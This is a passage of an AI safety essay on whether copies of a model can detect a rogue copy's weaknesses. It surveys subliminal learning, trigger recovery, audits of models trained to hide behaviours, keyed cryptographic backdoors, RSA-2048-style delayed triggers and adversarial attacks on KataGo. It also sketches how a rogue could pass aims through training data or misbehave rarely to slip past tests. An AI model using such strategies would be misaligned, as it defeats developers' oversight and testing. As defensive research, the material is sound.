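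*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the starting weights matter, using small Pythia models that differ in known ways. Each run compared the student's probability of naming its teacher's preferred animal with that of control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student's probability exceeded that of every control, and how much it typically rose in those cases.

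| Teacher and student | Runs exceeding every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Identical models are by far the most susceptible, but the trait can also pass between unrelated models. Among the OLMo models, sharing starting weights mattered no more than sharing training data. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text instead of numbers.

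Subliminal learning is a shared blind spot in the strict sense because copies share the weakness and also fail to detect it. Cloud and colleagues showed a model lists of numbers and asked it to tell apart the outputs of teachers with different traits, which it could not do to any useful degree. Having a thousand copies inspect the lists would not help a developer if every copy saw only ordinary numbers, yet any student with the same starting weights could acquire the trait when trained on the lists.

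A rogue copy could benefit from this weakness without finding or understanding it. Suppose the rogue writes routine training data for the next version of its model. The defending copies check the data, find nothing wrong and approve it, and the new version acquires some of the rogue's bad aims. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways to prevent a trait from being passed on require knowing what the trait is.

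Researchers disagree about how reliably this would happen. Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. At one setting, a student model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers when those instructions matched its training, but in only 12.9 percent when the researchers left them out. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

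Tang and colleagues did get a trait to pass while training all the weights, so the effect is not just a product of LoRA. Their model had 160 million parameters, though, which is tiny by current standards. A rogue that relied on the effect would still be taking a large risk, because the trait might not pass at all or might appear only under particular instructions.

### Reading the signal another way

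A method that uses a closely related model can detect the signal that copies cannot detect when they inspect the data. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave an assistant model, OLMo 3 7B, a secret desire to harm the user, along with an instruction to act helpfully because there was no opportunity to do harm. The assistant then gave ordinary advice on everyday dilemmas, and Amram removed any answers that seemed suspicious.

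Amram didn't ask a model whether the remaining answers looked suspicious. Instead, the base model calculated how probable each answer would be if it followed a description of an assistant that secretly wants to do harm, and how probable it would be after a neutral description. The score for a batch is

score = sum over answers of [log P(answer, given the harmful description) − log P(answer, given the neutral description)]

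A single answer is weak evidence, but small differences accumulate. If each answer were 1.1 times as probable under the harmful description, thirty answers together would be about 17 times as probable.

Amram reports how often the score ranks a batch from the secretly harmful assistant above a batch from an ordinary one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. With thirty answers per batch, the base model scored 0.94. The assistant that had written the answers scored 0.36 when asked directly which instructions had produced them, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. A base model from a different family, Qwen, still scored 0.82 with the probability method.

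The same approach worked on number lists. It separated lists by an owl-loving assistant from lists by a train-loving one with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.61 for the assistant that had produced them. The base model scored only 0.70, and the assistant 0.02, at separating the owl lover's lists from those of an assistant with no special instructions. A score of 0.02 is as informative as 0.98 if defenders know to reverse it. Amram points out that this takes labeled examples, but defenders could produce some for a trait they already suspect by giving copies known instructions.

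This is a clear case of models in one lineage failing to recognize a secret desire that a different use of nearly the same weights detects. But the method needs a list of suspected intentions. Given a vague description such as "a hidden intention", it mostly detects that the assistant had special instructions of some kind. The secret desire also came from a prompt rather than from training. Amram cites a study in which auditors mostly failed to find a secret loyalty instilled by fine-tuning, even when they had the base model generate text.

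### Testing another copy

Research on backdoors gives the most direct comparison between introspection and testing. A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a model through its training data and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two models with backdoors to name their own triggers, and scored each guess from 0 (no overlap with the real trigger) to 1 (exactly right). Both models scored 0. After training to help them reason backward from the bad behavior to its cause, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042 on the best of 200 guesses.

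The researchers then let the models test their guesses. A model proposed a trigger, and an automated system added it to requests that the model should refuse and checked whether a fixed copy of the model misbehaved. Training rewarded triggers that worked and were short. Within a few training steps, the model abruptly began to name its trigger accurately. Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers to filter inputs, detecting triggers with an average accuracy of 95.6 percent across five types of backdoor.

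The model that made the guesses started with the same weights as the copy it tested. A model may therefore find a flaw by testing a copy even when it has the same flaw and can't detect it by introspection. But Shen and colleagues knew what misbehavior the backdoor caused and could check for it automatically. They also assumed that the trigger would be short and would work on most requests. A tester searching for an unknown kind of flaw would have no specific behavior to check for.

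*AuditBench* comes closer to a search for unknown flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models one hidden behavior each, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. An investigating AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With an ordinary chat interface, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

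Some behaviors were easy to find because they appeared in ordinary conversation, even though the models would not confess to them. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Better tools helped with other models but made little difference with these.

These results show that outside testing can find behavior a model doesn't report, but they are weaker evidence about blind spots. Many of the models had readily disclosed the behavior before the researchers trained them not to, so they were concealing it rather than failing to recognize it. The investigator also came from a different model family than the models it examined. A copy might have done better because it could predict the model's responses, or worse because it would treat the hidden behavior as normal.

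The introspection add-on did about as well as the best outside tool. Shenoy and colleagues gave it to an AI investigating the same 56 models and measured a 59 percent success rate, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58 percent for their best tool, so the add-on's lead is probably small.

Developers can also make testing part of a model's training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model acts as both attacker and defender, writing requests meant to get past its safeguards and then trying to respond safely. When the researchers trained only the attacker, its attacks gradually converged on a few themes, whatever starting topics they gave it. Training both roles together produced much more varied attacks, probably because the defender kept learning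 to resist the old ones.

For defending copies, this suggests that repairing flaws as they are found can help uncover different ones. But the study compared two ways of generating attacks, so its result doesn't show how many of the attacks the model could have named if asked. Both sides were also the same model, and the defender could not have trained on a kind of attack that the attacker never produced.

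### Reading a copy's activations

Defenders can look inside a copy as well as test its behavior. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and Chua, 2025) describes models, called oracles, that are trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In one demonstration, a model had to help a user guess a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game. Oracles could also recover harmful tendencies that a model had gained from fine-tuning and that appeared nowhere in the text it was reading.

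A developer can build an oracle from a copy of the model it will examine. This gives defending copies information about the model that the model lacks about itself, but in practice the information is unreliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented answers and vagueness among the problems, and notes that an oracle may appear to succeed by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but performed worse overall than the best tools that used only the model's outputs.

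Training can also give oracles their own blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were concealing a particular word. The training was meant to produce specialists, but some oracles became unable to read the concept they had trained on. A developer who trains oracles on examples of a known flaw therefore needs to check that the oracles can still detect it.

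### When the judge is also a copy

Every test needs a way to tell whether a result is a failure. In the backdoor experiment, the researchers had defined misbehavior in advance. A wrong sum or a program that crashes is just as easy to check. But if the flaw is biased advice or a habit of trusting the wrong people, the developer may have to use another model to judge the output, and a copy may rate the failure as acceptable.

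Repeating the test won't help if the judge shares the flaw and classifies the flawed behavior as normal, because it will pass every failure.

Some evidence suggests that models lean toward finding nothing wrong. In another of Amram's tests, models had to choose which of six sets of instructions had produced an answer, and one option was no special instructions. GPT-4.1 chose that option for 91 percent of answers and the OLMo assistant for 62 percent, although it was correct for only about one in six. These cases were hard because the answers themselves were harmless. The results show that a judge can miss a sign of bad intentions, but not that it would excuse a harmful act.

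Goel and colleagues found that graders favor models whose errors resemble their own. This bias is closer to the problem, but their study concerned exam answers. A direct test would give copies a flaw, let them expose it in one another, and count how often a copy marked the failure as a pass. *AuditBench* did not measure this because it used a separate classifier to score its investigators' guesses.

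A biased judge can also pass its bias to another model. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) had a biased model choose the better of two answers, then trained a student model on those choices. The student's behavior shifted toward the judge's bias, although the judge wrote none of the text. If a developer uses defending copies to choose training examples for the next model, their choices alone may pass on a flaw that the copies can't recognize.

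## Weaknesses that only one side can find

A rogue AI no more capable than its defending copies might use a weakness that they could never find, if it has information they lack. Similarly, a builder who kept a spare key can enter a house that an equally clever burglar cannot. The argument favoring defenders, that a copy can find whatever the rogue can, assumes that both search with the same information.

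### Flaws with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

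A backdoor of this kind is undetectable if, without the key, no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible key is not efficient in this sense, and adding more defenders would not make it practical. If the work doubles with each binary digit of the key, a million times as much computing power lets them search keys that are only 20 digits longer.

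Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker with a secret key can alter any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), however it was trained, so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions disagree. Reading the weights does not help anyone find such an input, though it might reveal that someone has added something to the model, because the researchers did not try to disguise the addition. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

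They also prove that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve for one type of network, and that a faint pattern in random data is hard to detect for another. In both cases the planter runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

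Neither result shows that anyone could hide such a flaw in a large language model from a developer who can study its weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) cover more kinds of model in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which proves a similar result for deep networks. Their backdoor lets whoever planted it produce very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which could help a hostile input pass for a harmless one. Even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling whether a network contains the backdoor. But the proof requires the network's first layer to be random, fixed and smaller than the input, and its later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Large language models learn their first layer during training, so the proof does not cover them.

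*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to models that have finished training. It proves that the altered weights look like harmless weights with a little random noise added. A tester who sees only the altered model would therefore miss the backdoor, but a developer who compares the model with a saved copy of the original would presumably notice the change.

Even an undetectable flaw gives a rogue no advantage over its copies unless only the keyholder can use it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 fails this test, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better. Defenders still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted a backdoor, but they would find through an ordinary search that the model was easy to fool. The 2026 backdoor does give its planter an exclusive advantage,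 under standard cryptographic assumptions.

There is now more reason to doubt those assumptions. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardized cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. That same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, several of which rest on lattice problems. If someone finds a fast way to solve the problem behind a planted flaw, the flaw loses its mathematical protection, and defenders who know the solution may be able to detect it.

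### What the planter must have done beforehand

A rogue AI that only searches for flaws gains nothing from these results, because without the key it faces the same hard problem as everyone else. To benefit, it must have planted the flaw itself or obtained the key from whoever did. If it planted the flaw, it must have done so before anyone suspected the AI, while it still had a part in training the model.

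The key also has to remain available after the flaw is planted. A copy that plants a flaw during a task has the key only within that task. Other copies of the same model won't have it, and neither will a rogue that appears later, unless the first copy stored it somewhere they can find it.

An attacker who writes only some of a model's training data probably can't plant a flaw that only they can find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell the model how to respond. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. If 5,000 labeled examples are enough to teach it, a defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard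 for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the planter and the defender became more successful together as the number of examples grew, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The argument assumes that defenders have examples of triggered inputs and know which ones they are. If the trigger has never appeared, defenders may have none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover planters who tailor the training inputs to a secret, or subliminal learning, where the danger is a general trait rather than a trigger.

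Planted triggers that do not rely on cryptography can be easy to catch. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detection method on language models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It caught 99.3 percent of triggers on average, and retraining with the triggers it identified cut the attacks' success rate from 95 percent to 1 percent. The method also flagged 5 percent of harmless inputs. If one input in a million contained a trigger, defenders would get about 50,000 false alarms for each real trigger.

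### Removing a flaw without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a flaw without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its method of removing backdoors to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers to 15 percent of questions, scattered at random. Someone who wants to know 20 + 30 can do the following:

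1. Pick a random number, such as 7.
2. Use the program to calculate 20 + 7 and 30 − 7.
3. Use it again to add the two results, 27 and 23.
4. Repeat this with other random numbers and take the majority answer.

Each attempt involves three calculations, so it goes entirely right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). The majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99 percent of the time. A planter who had corrupted the answer to "20 + 30" would gain nothing, because the program almost never has to answer that question. (The real version uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that each question on its own is completely random.)

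Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work on a model if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or if they depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. These conditions concern the correct answers, not the suspect model, so someone who plants a weakness in the model cannot interfere with them. But no known formula of this kind determines whether a message is an attack, so the methods cannot yet be used on a language model that works as a guard.

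The 2022 paper on planting backdoors also considers ways to neutralize them. One is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works against backdoors that need only tiny changes to the input, but a planter who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a planter can rebuild any network so that ordinary training leaves it unchanged. However, a model that doesn't change during training ought to make its developer suspicious.

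A developer can also prevent the planter from inserting the weakness. If the planter needs to control the random numbers used in training, the developer can supply them and require a mathematical proof that the training used them. Producing such a proof currently takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also doesn't help a developer who relies on the suspect system to design the training as well as run it.

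### A trigger that nobody can produce yet

Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, has a simpler example of a flaw that testing cannot find. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, known to be the product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees those two primes, and then turns on its users. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that the model can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but testers can't show it the right answer without factoring the number, even if they know exactly what the trigger is. Their chance of guessing the primes is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so a million more copies would make no difference.

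Any condition that is easier to recognize than to produce would serve the same purpose. For example, a model could wait for a date after its training ends. Testers can fake the date, but they may not be able to fake all the other evidence that would accompany it.

The rogue can't produce the factors of RSA-2048 either, but it only has to wait for someone else to publish them. This is an exception to the argument that a rogue cannot plan around something no copy can find, because the plan only requires it to recognize the factors. If the condition is in the shared weights, the defending copies have it too, and they might all go rogue at the same moment without communicating.

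Even if nobody sabotaged it, a model that was hiding its aims during training could settle on such a condition by itself. It would have to do so before the tests that the condition is meant to defeat, so this case also requires a model that was rogue before anyone suspected it.

Work on the model's internals is more promising than testing, because some part of the model has to check for the factors. Without factoring anything, developers might find that part or change the model's activations so that it behaves as if the check had succeeded. Some training methods already search for harmful changes to a model's activations instead of harmful inputs, and train the model to behave well despite those changes.

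*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests having a second model describe a trigger instead of producing it. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write down, and the second model would then estimate how the first would behave on such an input. According to the post, a more capable version of the same model should be able to do this because it knows every condition that the original knows, but the introspection experiments give reason to doubt that a copy can report all such knowledge.

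A model could also carry out its check in a way too tangled for anyone to recognize. No efficient general method exists for deciding whether two complicated circuits do the same thing, so developers could not count on finding the check by comparing the model with a harmless one.

A developer may solve a difficult puzzle before the public does, and could then show the solution to its models in a controlled test. A rogue model that relied on such a puzzle would be betting that this won't happen.

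### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Defenders get another chance when the trigger finally appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, written at the Alignment Research Center, analyze it as a game between someone who plants a backdoor and someone who tries to detect it:

1. The planter chooses a function f, which gives a yes-or-no answer to every input, and a distribution D, which determines how often each input occurs.
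2. Chance picks one input from D to be the trigger, x*.
3. The planter chooses an altered function, f*. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The detector receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The detector can read the whole function it receives, and could win half the time by guessing. Roughly, a class of functions is *defendable* if some detector can win almost every time, whatever the planter does. The trigger has to be random because a planter who chose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

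If computing power is unlimited, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The detector can win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

Suppose f and f* differ on one input in a million. The detector can record the received function's answers to 1,000 random inputs and train a replacement on them. There is only about a 0.1 percent chance that any of those answers is altered. If 1,000 examples are enough to learn f, the replacement will usually answer the trigger as f would, and its disagreement with f* will reveal the backdoor. (The actual strategy trains many replacements and takes a vote.) This works better the rarer the altered answers are, so a trigger that nobody could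 find in advance may be easy to notice when it arrives. But a function as flexible as a large language model might need so many examples that the sample would include altered answers.

With limited computing power, a detector can still work for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For small decision trees, detection can be even easier than learning, at least when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree leads each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a billion goes through 40 or more questions. A planter who is allowed to alter only a tiny share of answers has to put the trigger at the end of a very long path, so the detector can find it by counting questions.

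No efficient method can detect backdoors in general circuits of moderate size if one-way functions exist and planters can efficiently scramble circuits so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled circuits with the same behavior. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that such scrambling is possible, but Bogdanov and colleagues say that backdoors that depend on it are far from practical.

Christiano and colleagues studied this game because it resembles the problem of a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like training. They acknowledge that a real model's trigger, unlike the game's, need not be random. A rogue model would respond to something testers can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. They are also wary of detectors that rely on learning, since a similar learning process may have produced the bad behavior. They have more hope for "mechanistic" methods, which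 examine how a function reaches its answer, for example by counting the questions in a decision tree. But they have few examples of such methods.

Developers also have access to the records of how they trained the model, an advantage that the game leaves out. In the impossibility proof for circuits, a detector who had the secret the planter started from could easily recognize the trigger.

### What a rogue learns after it diverges

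Even a rogue that planted nothing and isn't waiting for a signal may know things that its copies don't. Two copies with identical weights have different knowledge as soon as they read different documents. One that has spent a month maintaining a company's network may know about a forgotten password or an unmonitored server. If the rogue has had further training, its abilities may differ too. The rogue also knows its own plan, and therefore which weakness it needs.

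This advantage does not require the rogue to have misbehaved before it was suspected, since it may have learned about the server while doing honest work.

Defenders can recover much of this knowledge if they keep good records. A developer that has stored everything the rogue read and did can give the same material to a defending copy, which then knows most of what the rogue knew. If the rogue received further training, the developer can repeat that training on another copy and study the result. Neither approach works for anything the rogue learned after escaping to computers outside the developer's control.

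Saved versions of a model can also show when it went wrong. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten checks would find the first bad version among 1,000. The method requires a test that recognizes the problem, and it could miss a problem that came and went.

Defenders can close a weakness without knowing who meant to use it or why, which limits the advantage a rogue AI gets from knowing its own plan. Defenders also have secrets, such as which servers are decoys and which actions set off an alarm. A rogue that used to work on the defense may know these too, so developers have reason to change the decoys and alarms often and to tell each copy of the AI only what it needs to know.

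Not even a perfect copy could predict a plan that depends on chance. A rogue might misbehave on a small, random share of its tasks and hope that none of them is a test. Suppose that it passes n tests and then performs m real tasks that it cannot tell apart from tests. If every rate of misbehavior seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in real use is

m / (n + m + 1)

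After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 9 percent over the next 1,000 tasks and 99 percent over the next million. Defenders are in a much better position if a single failure is not disastrous, because if they notice it, they can stop the model before it fails again.

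## Go programs: a weakness that self-play missed and repair did not remove

Researchers found a weakness in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. Nobody had planted the weakness, and exploiting it requires no secret key. KataGo had trained for years by playing copies of itself without correcting it. A program that plays Go badly then found it, and repeated attempts to repair it have failed. This is probably the closest any experiment has come to a contest between an attacker and a model's own copies, although the attacker was not a copy.

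### How KataGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo's creator, David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a program that learns only from games against itself. Its training repeats three steps:

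1. Two copies play a game. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue.
2. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search preferred and predicts the winner more accurately.
3. The improved network plays the next games.

Players of computer Go measure a program's search in *visits*, roughly the number of future positions it examines before each move. More visits make the program play better.

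It was reasonable to expect self-play to expose weaknesses, because if one copy of the program has a bad habit, the other can win by punishing it, and both then learn from the result. Mathematicians have proved that idealized versions of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go suits the method because one player's gain is always the other's loss and the rules allow only a limited set of moves. But real training stops far short of the ideal, because Go has too many positions to work through them all.

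### An opponent trained to exploit it

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed version of KataGo, the *victim*, which could not learn from its losses. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network but not reading its weights.

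The adversary started with random weights and at first would have lost to almost any opponent, so the researchers began by training it against early, weak versions of KataGo. When it was winning often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and then let KataGo search more.

The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for one day), or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

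Wang and colleagues repaired this weakness by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they ran the same search against the repaired program, they found a much more serious weakness.

They call the second method the *cyclic attack*. On the board, it works roughly like this:

1. The adversary forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
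2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a large ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually takes away the empty points next to it.
4. It captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, which any amateur would see. Instead it typically keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99 percent, often until one move before it loses the ring.

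The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on a good home computer.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training this adversary took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Some of the same researchers later raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the figure to about 10 percent.

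The adversary beat KataGo without being good at Go. It loses to amateurs, including a novice on the research team. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, points out that the adversary was at a disadvantage in that match because it predicted its human opponent's moves as if they were KataGo's. Still, the results form a loop like rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even a novice can beat the adversary.

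People can also carry out the attack themselves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

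A match in July 2026 shows how hard KataGo is to beat by ordinary means. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as quoted in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. By contrast, a weaker player who knew how to exploit KataGo's weakness could beat it even after giving it a much larger handicap than Shin received.

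### How far the weakness is shared

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low rates understate how much the programs have in common, because the adversary still planned as if its opponent were KataGo and so kept mispredicting the replies. People who understood the cyclic attack and could adapt it have used it to beat both programs, as well as two others, FineArt and Sai.

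These programs do not share KataGo's weights, but their developers trained them in similar ways. So an attacker who finds a weakness in one system may be able to use the same idea against similarly trained systems, even when the exact moves fail.

Versions of a single program can also have different weaknesses. The adversary that beat the finished KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a still earlier one. An adversary trained against the earliest version did badly against both later ones. Defenders who test an old version of a model may therefore miss weaknesses in the new one.

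### Three attempts at repair

David Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the May network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly altered version of the cyclic attack.

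Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after it had run for longer, along with two of their own. All three involve *adversarial training* or a change in the network's design:

- **Training on known attacks.** Wu kept adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training games, until they made up a few tenths of a percent of the total.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
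- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly.

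They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table's last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with the power used to train the victim.

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compared with victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
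| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure makes the defense look stronger than it is. The researchers trained the vision transformer only briefly, and most of the attacker's compute went into the original adversary, which they already had. Training that adversary further took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the victim.

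Almost all successful attacks were cyclic. They differed in the size and location of the ring, and especially in the shape of the small group inside it. A human hardly notices these differences and can defend against every version in the same way. The defended programs had learned to handle the particular rings they were trained on, but did not reliably handle others. One adversary in the nine-round test started from a version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, but still ended up using one.

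The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as input, so it had the information it needed.

Repair worked well against attacks that had already appeared. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to 0, and the cyclic adversary's from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, which produced the attack that won 75 percent of games against the May network. That extra training used about 0.7 percent as much computing power as it took to train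 the victim.

The figures of 0.7 percent and 9 percent do not fairly compare attack with defense, because the victim's total covers all of KataGo's training, only a tiny part of which concerned cyclic positions. A developer who cared more about this weakness than about playing strength could have devoted far more training to it.

The nine-round defense is a better test of that, and its results are mixed. Two newly trained adversaries beat the final program most of the time at 512 visits, but one won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, and the other also failed when the program searched more. The adversary from the last round won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The defense also weakened the program, which lost 66 percent of its games against the unhardened version of KataGo it had started from.

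### Why copies did not find it

In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, its owner is unlikely to defend it and the other copy is unlikely to attack it. The games then contain few examples of such a ring being lost, so training doesn't correct the mistake, and more self-play would mostly add similar games.

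This explanation fits the shared blind spots that matter in a contest between AI copies. The flaw in KataGo's judgment also affected where it looked for flaws. The adversary avoided this problem because it did not start from KataGo's judgment. Wang and colleagues started it with random weights partly because they assumed an attacker could not copy KataGo's. They add that a random start also encourages the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of merely becoming a better player.

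The vision transformer is further evidence that the cause is broader than the details of one network. It had a different design and had learned only from its own games, yet it also misjudged rings. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

Self-play may not be the whole cause either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, then had each play the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. One of them, an ordinary convolutional network, lost to the attack in 70 percent of games, even though it had not learned from self-play. Perhaps strong human players produce such rings so rarely that a network can't learn from their games how to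 handle them.

The second network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost to the attack in only 24 percent of games. This large improvement suggests that design can matter, even though a transformer alone did not solve the problem. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and several defended versions of KataGo did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

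The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. In April 2026, KataGo's training project began using a new, very strong large network for self-play. Their results do not establish how well this network would resist an adversary trained specifically against it.

### A search that the defenders could have run

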